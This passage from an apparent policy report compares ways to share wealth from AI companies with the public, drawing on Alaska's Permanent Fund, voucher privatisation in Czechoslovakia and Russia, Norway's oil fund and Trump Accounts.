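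In 1985 a working group of the Social Democratic Party, a small centrist party in Britain, proposed a faster method. Each year, companies would issue 1.5 new shares to a public fund for every 100 existing ones, according to openDemocracy's *Citizen ownership*. The fund would own a tenth of each company after about seven years and half after 47. The party adopted the idea of a fund in 1986 against its leaders' wishes, but never governed.

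Alaska needed neither a share levy nor higher taxes, because the state owned the land above its largest oil field.

### How Alaska's fund works

In 1969 oil companies paid Alaska about $900 million for the right to drill in the north of the state. Legislators soon spent the money, and many residents thought they had little to show for it. In November 1976 voters approved, by about two to one, a constitutional amendment that created the Alaska Permanent Fund.

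The amendment requires the state to save at least 25% of its mineral royalties, lease payments and similar income. A royalty is the landowner's share of what a company extracts, and at the largest field it is usually an eighth. On $100 of oil, the state gets $12.50 in royalties, and about $3.13 of that goes to the fund. A 1980 law raised the fund's share to 50% for newer leases. Neither rule covers oil taxes, so the state has always been free to spend most of its oil money.

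The fund's first deposit was $734,000. By the end of June 2026 the fund had grown to $91.9 billion, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). Most of the growth now comes from investments. In 1982 the year's oil revenue equalled 12.2% of the fund's value, but by 2016 it was 0.6%.

The fund has two parts. The state can invest the principal but can't spend it without amending the constitution. Interest, dividends, rents and profits from selling assets go into the earnings reserve, which legislators can spend by an ordinary majority vote.

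Under the formula that Alaska adopted in 1982, the dividend depends on the fund's income over five years:

dividend per person = ½ × 21% × total income of the last five years ÷ number of recipients

If the fund earns $4 billion a year, the five-year total is $20 billion. The formula takes 21% of that, or $4.2 billion, and pays out half. With 600,000 recipients, each gets $3,500. The formula counts only gains on assets the fund has sold and income it has collected, so a rise in share prices doesn't increase the dividend until the fund sells.

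### The first plan and *Zobel v. Williams*

Alaska originally planned to pay larger dividends to people who had lived there longer. Under a 1980 law, each adult would get $50 for every year of residence since Alaska became a state in 1959, so someone who had lived there the whole time would receive $1,050.

Ronald and Patricia Zobel, who had moved to Alaska in 1978, sued. The state argued that the plan gave people a reason to stay, encouraged them to care about how the state managed the fund, and rewarded past contributions. In *Zobel v. Williams* (1982), the US Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the couple. It found that payments for years before 1980 could not act as an incentive, since those years were over. It also held that a state may not rank its citizens by how long they have lived there, reasoning that it could otherwise do the same with taxes or schools.

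The legislature had already passed a substitute, so that year the state paid everyone $1,000. Children, refugees and foreigners with permanent residence qualify for the full amount. Applicants must have lived in Alaska for at least a year, and the state excludes some prisoners.

### Whether people worked less

The dividend's effect on work is hard to measure because almost all Alaskans receive it. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared Alaska with a weighted average of other states, including Utah, Wyoming and Washington. They chose the weights so that this "synthetic" Alaska resembled the real one in employment, age, education and industry between 1977 and 1981, and tracked both until 2014.

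| Outcome | Difference in Alaska, 1982–2014 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people aged 16 and over with a job | +0.1 percentage points | −3.0 to +3.3 |
| Share working part-time | +1.8 points | +0.4 to +3.2 |
| Weekly hours of those with jobs | −0.8 hours | −1.8 to +0.2 |

To see whether such gaps could arise by chance, the two economists repeated the comparison 1,836 times, pretending that the dividend had begun in other states or other years. About 94% of these tests produced a larger employment gap than Alaska's, so there is no sign that people stopped working altogether.

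But the confidence interval is wide enough to include a fall in employment of about 1.7 points, which is what studies of lottery winners imply for a dividend of this size. Jones and Marinescu suggest that some people wanted to work less, but that others found jobs because residents spent their dividends in local shops and restaurants. They estimate that this spending would have added about one point to employment, leaving a net fall of 0.7 points.

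This explanation may not apply to a national dividend from AI companies. Alaska's fund earns its money around the world, so each October the dividend brings outside money into a small economy. An American AI fund would get much of its cash from American companies or from selling shares to American investors, who would then have less to spend or invest elsewhere.

Part-time work rose by about 17% from its earlier level, and the increase appears mostly among married women. It could mean that full-time workers cut their hours or that people without jobs took part-time ones. The result also depends on which states are used for comparison. When Jones and Marinescu used the same mix of states for both outcomes, the rise in part-time work shrank to 1.1 percentage points, which could be chance, and employment came out 3.2 percentage points higher.

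In a 2017 survey that the two economists cite, 55% of Alaskans thought the dividend made no difference to people's willingness to work, while 21% thought it made people more willing and 16% thought it made them less willing.

### Poverty and inequality

The dividend does more for people with little other income. Matthew Berman and Random Reamey of the University of Alaska Anchorage calculated household incomes with and without it and found that it kept roughly 15,000 to 25,000 people a year above the poverty line, in a state of about 700,000. Berman later found large effects among Indigenous people in rural Alaska, where jobs are scarce and fuel and food are expensive. These calculations assume that people would have earned the same without the dividend, which seems reasonable given the employment results.

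The evidence on inequality is less clear. An equal payment narrows the relative gap between rich and poor when it arrives, because $1,000 is a larger share of a small income. But Kozminski and Baek reported in 2017 that inequality in Alaska rose after larger dividends. One possible reason is that richer households invest the money while poorer ones spend it. Their study follows one state over time, and oil booms affect both dividends and high salaries, so it is weak evidence that the dividend itself widened the gap.

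### Larger payments

The average dividend in the employment study was $1,495 per person in 2010 dollars, so a $12,000 payment would be about eight times as large. If every effect grew in proportion, the lottery evidence would imply a fall in employment of almost 14 percentage points, and local spending would offset about eight of them. This is not a forecast, but it shows how an effect too small to detect in Alaska could matter a great deal with a larger payment.

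The effect on work might not grow in proportion to the payment. Few people can leave a job for $1,495, but $12,000 per person would give a couple with two children $48,000, which they could realistically live on. The lottery studies found little sign of a threshold at which the effect jumps, but most of the prizes were small.

Alaskans can also treat the dividend as a bonus. An Anchorage financial adviser interviewed in White's (2026) *How to make the most of this year’s $1,200 Permanent Fund check* recommends splitting it equally among spending, saving and "splurging". People who depended on a payment for rent would use it very differently, and would suffer much more if the state cut it.

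### The 2016 cut

For more than three decades the state paid what the formula required. The dividend reached $2,072 in 2015. By then oil prices had collapsed, and Alaska had relied on oil for most of its budget since abolishing its income tax in 1980.

In June 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money that legislators had approved for dividends. Each resident received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. Bill Wielechowski, a Democratic state senator, sued with two Republican former senators. They argued that the dividend formula was law and that the money should be transferred automatically.

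The Alaska Supreme Court rejected this in 2017. The state constitution generally forbids reserving revenue for a particular purpose, so that each legislature can decide how to spend the state's money. The 1976 amendment made an exception for putting oil money into the fund, but the court found no exception for spending the fund's income. The legislature must therefore approve the dividend every year, and the governor can veto it.

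### One draw for two purposes

In 2018 the legislature decided to use the fund to pay for government as well. Under the new law it can take a percentage of the fund's average value each year:

yearly draw = 5% × average value in the first five of the previous six fiscal years

The rate was 5.25% for the first three years. The formula leaves out the most recent year, so legislators know the amount before they write the budget. Averaging also spreads out the effect of a crash. If the fund lost half its value and stayed there, the draw would shrink by a tenth of its original size each year for five years.

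The law did not specify how much of the draw should go to dividends. It also left the 1982 formula in place, although the court had ruled that legislators could ignore it. Alaska has argued about the division every year since. The state has paid these amounts since 2022:

| Year | Dividend | Energy relief | Total per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $2,622 | $662 | $3,284 |
| 2023 | $1,312 | – | $1,312 |
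| 2024 | $1,404 | $298 | $1,702 |
| 2025 | $1,000 | – | $1,000 |
| 2026 | $1,000 | $200 | $1,200 |

The 2022 payment followed a surge in oil prices and came weeks before an election. The state Senate had voted for about $5,500 per person before the two houses agreed on a smaller sum. After inflation, the $1,000 paid in 2025 was worth slightly less than the $331 that Alaskans received in 1984.

For 2026, Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed a dividend of roughly $3,600, the full amount under the old formula. The legislature set it at $1,000, and nearly 600,000 people qualified, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). Alaska News' *Alaska's Permanent Fund had a banner year* (2026) puts that year's draw from the fund at $4.0 billion. The $1,000 dividend used about 15% of the draw, but Dunleavy's would have used more than half and left a budget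 gap of about $1.6 billion.

Higher oil revenue has since given the state more to divide. Smith (2026) reports in *Alaska schools set to receive $115M in war-driven oil revenue bonus* that schools will get part of the surplus. If paid out as dividends instead, that $115 million would have added about $190 to each one.

Some supporters of a larger dividend do not oppose public spending. In *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska’s response*, Keithley argues that cutting the dividend to pay for government hurts low- and middle-income families most. Nationally, the richest fifth of households averaged about $10,200 in income from investments and property in 2024, compared with $1,300 for the middle fifth. Such income helps protect households against rising prices, and the dividend gives ordinary Alaskans some of the same protection.

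He has a point about who pays for a smaller dividend. A dividend of $1,000 instead of $3,600 costs a family of four $10,400, which is 21% of an income of $50,000 but only 4% of an income of $250,000. An income tax that raised the same money would take far more from the richer family. It would also take some from people who work in Alaska but live elsewhere and so get no dividend. But poorer families depend more on public schools and health care, so a larger dividend would not help them if the state paid for it by cutting those services.

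### What voters have defended

Jay Hammond, who was governor when Alaska created the fund and the dividend, expected the payments to protect the fund. Most people pay little attention to a government's savings, but if spending them reduced everyone's yearly cheque, voters would punish the politicians responsible.

For a long time this seemed to work. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it should use some of the fund's earnings to pay for government, and 83% said no. Legislators left the dividend formula alone for another 17 years. In the 2017 survey, 40% of Alaskans said the dividend had made a great deal or quite a bit of difference to their lives over the previous five years. Sweden's wage-earner funds, which paid individuals nothing, never had this much support.

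Walker's cut also hurt him politically. He was unpopular by 2018 and dropped his re-election campaign weeks before the vote. Dunleavy won after promising to pay full dividends and repay what people had lost since 2016. The dividend was a prominent issue, though not the only one.

But the voters who wanted larger dividends did not get them. To make room in the budget, Dunleavy vetoed more than $400 million of spending in 2019, including $130 million for the University of Alaska. Opponents started a campaign to remove him from office, and he agreed to a much smaller cut for the university, spread over three years. In 2025 legislators set the dividend at $1,000 and overrode his veto of an increase in school funding. Many Alaskans wanted both the dividend and the services, but very few politicians supported bringing back the income tax that could have paid for both.

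Demand for dividends may threaten the fund's growth. Dunleavy proposed more than once to exceed the 2018 withdrawal limit to pay larger dividends, and the legislature refused. The rest of the budget also puts pressure on the fund. In the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, the fund provided about two-thirds of the revenue legislators were free to spend.

One result is that legislators have neglected to protect the principal against inflation, which they are supposed to do each year by moving money into it from the earnings reserve. Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026) reports that they moved nothing for the second year in a row. The transfer would not have changed the fund's total value, but without it more of the money remains available to spend. Dividends were small at the time, so it would be unfair to blame voters who wanted larger ones.

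The fund is in good condition. It was worth $65.1 billion in September 2020 and has grown by about 40% since, even after paying for much of the state budget. This is largely because the constitution bars legislators from spending the principal, and would do so even if nobody received a dividend. Norway's fund has survived without ever paying citizens directly.

Hammond was therefore right that people would defend their cheques, but their doing so protects a fund only if damaging the fund makes the cheques smaller. Under the 1982 formula it would have, because spending the fund's assets would have reduced the income that determined future dividends. Legislators have set the dividend each year since 2016, and since 2018 the dividend and the budget have come out of the same limited withdrawal from the fund. Residents who want larger cheques now have to ask the state to spend less on services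 such as schools and hospitals, or to withdraw more than the limit allows.

S. 4825 would put Americans in the same position from the start, since Congress would divide the AI fund's payout each year. If Congress put 15% of the total toward direct payments, as Alaska did in 2026, each person would get about $150 instead of $1,000.

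## Giving each citizen shares of their own

If Americans owned AI shares individually, the dividends would go straight to them, and Congress would have no yearly payout to divide. The main design choice is whether people can sell their shares. Shares are more useful to people who can sell them, since they could put the money toward a deposit on a home. But the buyers will mostly be people who already own shares, which is one reason Meidner rejected individual ownership for Sweden. In the 1990s the governments of Czechoslovakia and Russia tried individual ownership by giving citizens vouchers to exchange for shares in state companies.

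### Czech vouchers

In Czechoslovakia, an adult could pay about a week's wages for a book of voucher points to bid for shares. Fewer than a million people had registered by the end of 1991, according to *Market with Vouchers and Investment Funds*, and polls showed that most people distrusted the scheme. In January 1992, Harvard Capital and Consulting, a private fund unconnected to the university, guaranteed to buy back its investors' shares for about ten times the price of a voucher book. Other funds made similar offers, and most adults eventually took part.

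Most participants gave their points to a fund instead of choosing companies themselves. In the first wave, 264 funds collected 72% of the points, according to *Investment Privatization*. The Czech Republic held a second wave after Czechoslovakia split in 1993. IR Impact's *Governance Czech-Up* (1996) reports that by 1996 about 15 funds owned two-thirds of all shares on the Prague exchange. A ban on selling shares would not have prevented this concentration, because people had handed control to the funds before trading began.

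Citizens still owned shares in the funds, so in principle they would benefit if the companies did well. But the law limited each fund to 20% of any one company, so a manager could gain more by taking from a company than by improving it. If he helped a company become worth 10 million crowns more, a fund with a 20% stake gained only 2 million. If he got the company to sell a building to his own firm for 10 million less than it was worth, the fund lost 2 million and he gained 10 million. Czechs called this "tunnelling", and weak protection for small shareholders made it easy. Viktor Kožený, who founded the Harvard funds, moved abroad, and in 2010 a Czech court convicted him in his absence of defrauding their investors.

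*Firm Ownership Structures* (Kočenda and Valachy, 2002) finds that ownership became still more concentrated between 1996 and 1999, as holdings grew larger among every type of owner except banks. Concentration isn't bad in itself, since someone has to supervise the managers and a person with a handful of shares won't bother. But *Development of Ownership Structure and its Effect on Performance* (Kočenda) reports that concentration alone did not explain changes in companies' performance.

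### Russian vouchers

From October 1992, Russia gave every citizen, including children, a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles. People could sell it for cash immediately, and many did as prices rose more than twentyfold that year. In early 1993 a voucher sold for less than $10.

Investment funds mattered less in Russia. About 500 of them collected 23.2% of the vouchers, according to *Voucher Privatization Funds in the Russian Federation*, but their combined stake in the privatised companies was only roughly 6%. Managers and workers got far more, because the rules let them buy 51% of their own company on easy terms before anyone else could bid. According to surveys from 1994, they together owned around two-thirds of the average privatised company. Managers then bought shares from workers who needed the money.

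Voucher privatisation left ordinary Russians with little, but it did not by itself create the oligarchs. Russia's most famous fortunes came from separate deals in 1995 and 1996, when the government borrowed from a few well-connected banks and let them take control of major oil and metals companies in return.

The United States has stricter courts and a far more developed stock market, so tunnelling a company like Nvidia would be hard. But poorer people would face much the same pressure to sell, and selling may be sensible for them. A household with $1,000 of credit card debt at 22% pays $220 a year in interest. If it also owns $1,000 of shares that return 7%, or $70 a year, selling them to pay off the debt would leave it $150 a year better off. A ban on sales, meant to keep ownership widely spread, would cost this household that $150 a year.

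### Alaska Native corporations

The longest test of such a ban is in Alaska. In 1971 Congress settled the land claims of the state's Indigenous peoples by giving 44 million acres and $962.5 million to new corporations that they would own. There were 12 regional corporations, a thirteenth for people living outside Alaska, and about 200 village corporations. Nearly 80,000 people enrolled, and each typically received 100 shares in a regional corporation.

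The law originally banned share sales for 20 years. As the ban's end in 1991 approached, many shareholders feared that outsiders would buy the corporations and, with them, the land. Congress therefore extended the ban indefinitely but let each corporation's shareholders vote to lift it, and no regional corporation has done so. People can leave their shares to their heirs, but heirs who are neither Alaska Natives nor their descendants get no vote.

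The ban on selling shares kept the corporations Native-owned, but it did not make them good businesses. The economist Steve Colt found that by the early 1990s the regional corporations had lost most of their original cash in business ventures. Unhappy shareholders could vote out directors, but they couldn't sell their shares, and no outside buyer could take over a failing corporation. Some corporations later did very well from oil, minerals and government contracts. The law also makes each regional corporation share 70% of its timber and mineral revenue with the others, so shareholders' income depends less on which region has the resources. A scheme that gave people shares in different AI companies would need a similar sharing rule.

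Children born after the 1971 settlement did not automatically get shares. A couple with 100 shares each and four children could leave each child only 50. Several corporations have voted to issue new shares to younger people, which dilutes the older owners' stakes. Any one-time grant of shares to citizens will have the same problem within a generation.

### Mongolia's coal shares

In 2011 Mongolia decided to give every citizen shares in Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi, a state company that mines one of the world's largest coal deposits. Parliament passed the resolution in April 2012, two months before an election, according to gogo.mn's *Erdenes Tavan Tolgoi to pay dividends within this quarter*. Each person got 1,072 shares, which the government valued at 933 tugriks each, or 1 million tugriks in total (about $750 at the time). Politicians had promised voters 1.5 million tugriks. Together, citizens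 received 14.75% of the company, but they have had no ordinary stock market on which to sell their shares.

Coal prices then collapsed, and the company ran at a loss until 2017. In 2019 the prime minister ordered officials to organise the first dividend. Payments have varied greatly since then. Each holder received 256,000 tugriks after tax, or about $75, from the profits of 2023 (AKIpress, *Citizens of Mongolia to receive Erdenes Tavantolgoi 2023 dividend in April*, 2024). Each received 63,242 tugriks, or about $18, from those of 2025 (Oyun-Erdene, *ETT to payout 2025 dividends to shareholders by April 30*, 2026). The payment fell by 75% in two years, which can happen when people's shares are all in one company that sells one product.

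In February 2025 Mongolia's government let people choose through an app how to receive their dividends. Of the first 256,000 to respond, 243,000 chose cash and 12,000 chose a savings fund, according to gogo.mn (2025). Early respondents to an app may not be typical, but a 95% preference for cash suggests that many Mongolians would also have sold their shares if they could.

### Roemer's coupons

The American economist John Roemer designed a way to keep share ownership fairly equal without having the state run companies. His book *A Future for Socialism* (1994) proposes a separate currency for shares:

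1. Everyone receives the same number of coupons on reaching adulthood.
2. They spend the coupons on mutual funds, which use them to buy company shares. Nobody can buy these shares with money.
3. Owners receive dividends in cash. They can exchange one investment for another at coupon prices, but they can't sell for cash or give anything away.
4. When they die, their holdings return to the state, which issues coupons to new adults.

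Suppose two people start with 1,000 coupons each. One invests well and ends up with 3,000, while the other falls to 500. The first may get six times as much in dividends, but neither can leave their coupons to their children. The rules also prevent the poor from selling out early and the rich from buying more than their coupons allow. Courts would also have to refuse to enforce private deals to sell future dividends for immediate cash.

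Roemer had a political reason too. If a few people own most of a polluting industry, they gain a lot from weak rules and bear little of the harm. If everyone owns an equal share, the owners also suffer from the pollution, so they have less reason to lobby for pollution. This partly answers the worry that households with AI dividends would vote against safety rules, as long as they understand the danger and believe it affects them.

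Raising money is harder under Roemer's scheme. A company that issues new shares receives coupons, which it can't spend on chips or salaries. Roemer would let it exchange the coupons for investment funds at the state treasury and borrow the rest from banks. The treasury and the banks would then largely decide which companies could grow. An AI developer that needed tens of billions of dollars before it made a profit would have to persuade them, rather than private investors, to fund it.

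Critics also asked who would discipline bad managers. In an ordinary stock market, someone can buy control of a badly run company and replace its management, but with coupons no individual could buy enough shares. Roemer relied on banks to supervise companies, as Japan's main banks did at the time. The economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny objected in *The Politics of Market Socialism* (1994) that politicians would press such banks to protect jobs and favoured firms. Japan's experience soon gave this objection some support, as its banks spent much of the following decade lending to companies that could not repay, even though private investors owned the banks.

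Older owners may prefer companies that sell their factories and pay out everything now, because their shares will return to the state when they die. Regulators would have to limit such payouts.

These objections are much weaker if the coupons cover only part of each company. If 10% of every large AI company's shares traded for coupons and the rest for money, the companies could still raise cash from ordinary investors, and those investors could punish bad management by selling.

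### Trump Accounts

The United States already has individual investment accounts, called Trump Accounts, for nearly all its children. US citizens under 18 with a Social Security number qualify. By October 2026 there were nearly 70 million accounts, and the Treasury had opened more than 60 million of them automatically. But the government deposits $1,000 only for children born from 2025 to 2028. *Treasury sets auto-enrollment rules for Trump Accounts* (Almazora, 2026) notes that parents must still act to get the deposit.

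Families, friends and employers can together add up to $5,000 a year to a child's Trump Account. Charities and governments can give more if they give to a whole class of children, such as everyone born in one year or living in one state, according to the White House's *Landmark Dell Gift Supercharges Trump Accounts for America's Kids* (2025). The money normally has to go into a fund that tracks a broad index of American shares, does not borrow to invest and charges no more than 0.1% a year. The legal definition in the Federal Register excludes single-industry indexes, so an AI index fund would not qualify.

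These limits last until the end of the year in which the child turns 17, according to the IRS, the US tax agency. A baby born in 2026 could take money out from January 2044, though early withdrawals for most purposes bring a tax penalty. The accounts don't help the baby's parents if they lose their jobs to AI before then.

Tronco (2026) reports in *Elon Musk urges parents to claim their kids' Trump Accounts* that more than 27 million Trump Accounts held over $9 billion by December 2026. That is an average of about $330, most of it from Michael and Susan Dell, who pledged $250 to each of 25 million children. The official calculator projects that $1,000 will grow to $243,000 by age 55, assuming a return of about 10.5% a year. At 7%, it would grow to $41,000, and inflation would erode much of that.

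### Putting AI shares in the accounts

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted to put shares of AI companies into Trump Accounts, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. Harvey (2026) also reports in *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* that Microsoft and Meta had shown little interest in giving the government shares.

Donors have since moved faster than the government. In September 2026 the Treasury began to allow gifts of individual companies' shares. These shares usually have to stay in the account for five years or until the limits on investments end, whichever comes first. SpaceX, which develops AI as well as rockets, then pledged one new share for every active account, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, promised to match it. Two shares were worth about $255 on the day of the announcement. Lin (2026) calculates in *Elon Musk vows a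 SpaceX share for 'all kids in America'* that SpaceX's half of the pledged shares would dilute its owners by about 0.5% if all 70 million accounts qualified.

In *Billionaires are giving your kid stock. Should you say thank you?*, Brady (2026) lists several drawbacks of giving children company shares. One company's shares are riskier than an index fund, and a family can't sell them if the company gets into trouble. Parents also can't refuse particular shares, even if conflict-of-interest rules at work bar the family from owning them. Donors may favour places where they need goodwill. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, said her gift would put a little more emphasis on children near her home in central Texas, where the company has faced lawsuits and protests.

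In October, Anthropic instead committed 5% of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund, the same percentage that OpenAI had discussed giving the government. The fund is a company that Anthropic owns, not a charity, so Anthropic's leaders can decide how to use the money, as Brady points out. Musk urged Anthropic to give shares directly to the public instead, and the company did not say whether it would (Sorace, Nitzberg and Kazin, 2026, *Anthropic silent on whether it will distribute shares to Americans*). At the company's value after its first day of trading, 5% would come to $1,250 for each of 70 million children, or $256 for each American.

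Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also recommends that if unemployment reaches about 5%, Congress should let more people have these accounts and let the accounts hold more kinds of investment, including stakes in AI companies. Including adults would matter more than widening the investments, because a child with $1,000 in an S&P 500 fund already has roughly $400 in companies with large AI businesses. The main AI investments the accounts lack are shares in unlisted developers such as OpenAI, which are also the hardest to value and sell.

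### Security from repeal

Individual accounts are harder for a government to take back than a collective fund. Seizing them would mean taking private property from tens of millions of families, and US courts would probably require compensation. Sweden's centre-right parties understood this when they planned to divide the wage-earner funds among savers. Owners also have a reason to defend what they own. Senator Ted Cruz says Trump Accounts are about "making every child and every American a capitalist", according to the White House's *President Trump Rings in Trump Accounts with Historic Opening Bell Ceremony* (2026). Some of the president's opponents already support using the accounts, including Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, who has urged parents to put politics aside and consider them, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Critic Jared Polis Urges Parents To Put Politics Aside*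 (2026).

But a government can easily stop paying into new accounts. Britain gave every child born from September 2002 a Child Trust Fund with at least £250. A new government ended the payments in 2010. Children born from 2011 got nothing, although older children kept their accounts. The American $1,000 deposit will end with children born in 2028 unless Congress extends it. Existing accounts are not completely safe either. In 2010 Hungary's government pushed about 3 million people to move their private pension savings to the state by threatening their future state pensions.

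### Inequality over time

Accounts that start with equal deposits become unequal when some families add money. At a 7% return, $1,000 grows to about $3,400 in 18 years. If another child's parents also add $5,000 at the end of each year, that child will have about $173,000. The White House says that more than 86% of the first six million requests came from families earning less than $200,000, but about the same share of all American households earn less than that.

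The economist Darrick Hamilton called the accounts an attempt to "address wealth inequality on the cheap", according to Fortune (2025). He has long promoted "baby bonds", which give larger deposits to children from poorer families. Connecticut puts $3,200 into a trust for each baby whose birth is covered by the state's public health insurance for low-income people. This narrows the wealth gap at the start of adulthood, but recipients can spend the money after that.

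A collective fund that pays everyone the same social dividend avoids much of this. It includes people born later, nobody can sell their claim to it, and nobody inherits a larger one. Roemer's coupons have nearly the same advantages, though good and bad investments would create some inequality. Banning sales without taking shares back at death, as in the Alaska Native corporations, keeps outsiders from buying the shares but lets inheritance divide them unevenly.

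### Influence over companies

Millions of small owners have little influence unless someone combines their votes. SpaceX's gift would reduce the voting power of its existing owners by only about 0.1%, Lin calculates, and Musk would still control roughly 82% of the votes. Even if the company gave away many more shares, most would probably go unvoted, because individual American investors vote only about 30% of the shares they own. If people own shares through an index fund, the fund's managers vote for them. Mongolians own their coal shares personally, but the state holds the majority and decides when to pay a dividend.

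Individual shares can spread some of the income from AI companies without giving ministers a say over them, which is an advantage for people who fear government control of AI. A collective fund of the same size could use its votes as a single block, but the public would then depend on whoever ran it. The collective fund still seems better for replacing lost wages, since it can pay adults now and keep paying people who would have sold shares of their own.

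## Rules that protect a public fund from the government of the day

A government can damage a collective fund by spending its assets, as Sweden did when it moved 155 billion kronor from the AP funds to the state budget. Ministers can also make a fund invest in companies they want to favour, and officials can steal from it. Norway's oil fund has largely avoided these problems and has grown to about $420,000 per Norwegian, so most designers of public funds start by studying its rules.

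### How Norway's fund works

According to the Centre for Public Impact's *Public Impact Fundamentals*, the committee that first proposed Norway's oil fund wasn't sure the state could resist spending the money, so it also recommended limits on the budget. Parliament created the fund in 1990, but the government put nothing into it until 1996 because the budget was in deficit.

Money and decisions now pass through several hands:

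1. The state's income from oil and gas goes into the fund. This includes taxes on oil companies, earnings from the state's own share of oilfields, and dividends from the oil company Equinor.
2. Parliament votes each year on how much to move from the fund to the government's budget.
3. The finance ministry writes a mandate that sets the mix of investments, currently 70% shares and 30% bonds, and chooses an index for the fund to follow.
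4. The central bank, Norges Bank, manages the money. It chooses the investments and votes the shares without instructions from the ministry.

Norway's *Act relating to the Government Pension Fund* (2020) allows money to leave the fund only through the budget, with a narrow exception for emergencies. It also bars the government from borrowing to pay for its spending while the fund has money. Without that rule, ministers could leave the fund untouched and run up debts of the same size. The fund is legally an account at the central bank with no rights or obligations of its own, so ministers can't use it to guarantee a favoured company's loans.

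The fund must invest outside Norway. This keeps oil money from pushing up Norwegian wages and prices, and it stops politicians from using the fund to rescue a local shipyard. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Management mandate for the Government Pension Fund Global* (2017) also limits the fund to 10% of the voting shares in any company, with an exception for property companies. It can buy shares in an unlisted company only if the company's board has said it wants to list.

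The managers have little freedom to follow their own investment ideas. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Investment mandate Government Pension Fund Global* requires at least 60% of the share portfolio to overlap with the index. Trond Grande, the fund's deputy chief executive, said in October 2026 that the fund held somewhat less than the index in some large technology companies but could not move far from it (中财网's *全球最大主权财富基金三季度亏损近300亿美元，继续对大型科技股保持谨慎* (2026)). A 2026 Norwegian government white paper attributes about 97% of the fund's value to the money the state paid in and the return on the index.

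Finally, the fund publishes every investment it holds, so any journalist could find out if it bought shares in a company run by a minister's friend.

### What the fund owns and pays for

The fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner (about $2.35 trillion) on 30 September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). Its value had fallen by 670 billion kroner in three months, including 278 billion in investment losses.

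Technology companies made up 32.2% of its shares in the middle of the year, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Government Pension Fund Global Half-year report 2026* (2026). That comes to roughly $550 billion. Business Today's *Norway Wealth Fund Posts Record US$184 Billion Profit In First Half* (2026) lists the main AI-related holdings:

| Company | Fund's stake | Value |
|---|---|---|
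| Nvidia | 1.28% | $62 billion |
| Apple | 1.24% | $52 billion |
| Alphabet | 1.17% | $50 billion |
| Microsoft | 1.27% | $35 billion |

Norway's fund also owned 1.7% of Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Its stakes in Nvidia, Alphabet and Microsoft alone were worth about $26,000 per Norwegian. The $7 trillion fund that Sanders's office expects from S. 4825, the most radical American bill, would hold about $20,500 per American. Norway has already acquired a larger public stake in AI per person than the bill is expected to create, by buying small holdings at market prices.

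Norway's spending guideline lets the government use about 3% of the fund's value a year on average, the return the finance ministry expects after inflation. The government should spend well below 3% in a normal year so that it can spend more in a recession. For 2027 it proposed spending 608.4 billion kroner, or 2.7% of the fund (Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026)). That is about $11,600 per Norwegian, and it goes to public services instead of a social dividend.

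Norway's fund has earned about 4.5% a year after inflation and costs since 1998, so paying out 3% a year has been cautious. S. 4825 would allow 5%. If an AI fund earned only the 3% that Norway expects, paying out 5% would reduce its buying power by about 2% a year, or 45% over 30 years.

Norway's budget still depends heavily on world markets, even with withdrawals of less than 3% of the fund. The white paper estimates that the fund pays for about 27% of the central government's budget in 2026. If the fund lost a third of its value and did not recover, withdrawing the same percentage of it would leave a gap of about 9% of the budget.

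### What keeps the rules in place

None of these rules is hard to change. An ordinary majority in parliament can amend the Act, the ministry can rewrite its mandate, and the 3% guideline is not a law. The government exceeded the guideline during the pandemic in 2020 and later returned below it. In November 2025 the ministry replaced the fund's ethics rules three days after parliament asked for a review.

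The rules protect the fund mostly by making excessive withdrawals visible. All the state's oil income enters the fund first, so a government that wants to spend more must ask parliament for a larger withdrawal and explain why it is exceeding a percentage that every party knows. The white paper also stresses that successive governments and parliaments have broadly supported the arrangement. As with Sweden's AP funds, this agreement probably protects the fund more than any single rule does.

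Norway was also lucky to have a professional civil service, a free press and competitive elections before it discovered oil. A country without these institutions would benefit much less from copying the Act.

### The Santiago Principles

By 2008, Western governments were worried that sovereign wealth funds from China, Russia and the Persian Gulf would buy companies for political reasons. The funds wanted to keep investing abroad, so that year a group of them worked with the International Monetary Fund to write 24 voluntary rules, known as the Santiago Principles after the city where they agreed on them.

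Under the principles, a government should give its fund a clear legal basis and purpose, publish its rules for deposits and withdrawals, and separate the owner from the managers. Managers should invest on financial grounds, and a fund with other aims should disclose them publicly. Funds mostly assess their own compliance, and nobody penalizes those that break the principles.

Sven Behrendt, a political scientist, compared the funds' compliance in 2010 and found it very uneven. Funds owned by democracies generally complied more fully than those owned by autocracies. This makes it hard to tell whether following the principles improves results, since well-run countries probably both comply and invest well. Libya helped write the principles in 2008, the year its fund lost about $1.2 billion on trades with Goldman Sachs.

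The evidence is better on one practice the principles discourage, politicians making investment decisions. The economists Shai Bernstein, Josh Lerner and Antoinette Schoar studied 2,662 investments by 29 sovereign wealth funds. Funds that politicians helped run were much more likely to invest at home. They also tended to buy into industries whose share prices were high compared with profits, and those valuations typically fell over the following year. Funds that used outside managers did the reverse. Politicians may not have caused all of this difference, because they may get involved mostly in funds meant to develop the local economy. Still, an AI fund would hold highly valued companies at home, the kind of investment for which the study found political involvement had the worst results.

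### Malaysia: a prime minister in control

Malaysia's 1MDB shows how a fund can lose its money to theft. Najib Razak, who was both prime minister and finance minister, set it up in 2009 as a state-owned company to attract investment. He also chaired its board of advisers, and its constitution required his written approval for major investments and for hiring or firing directors.

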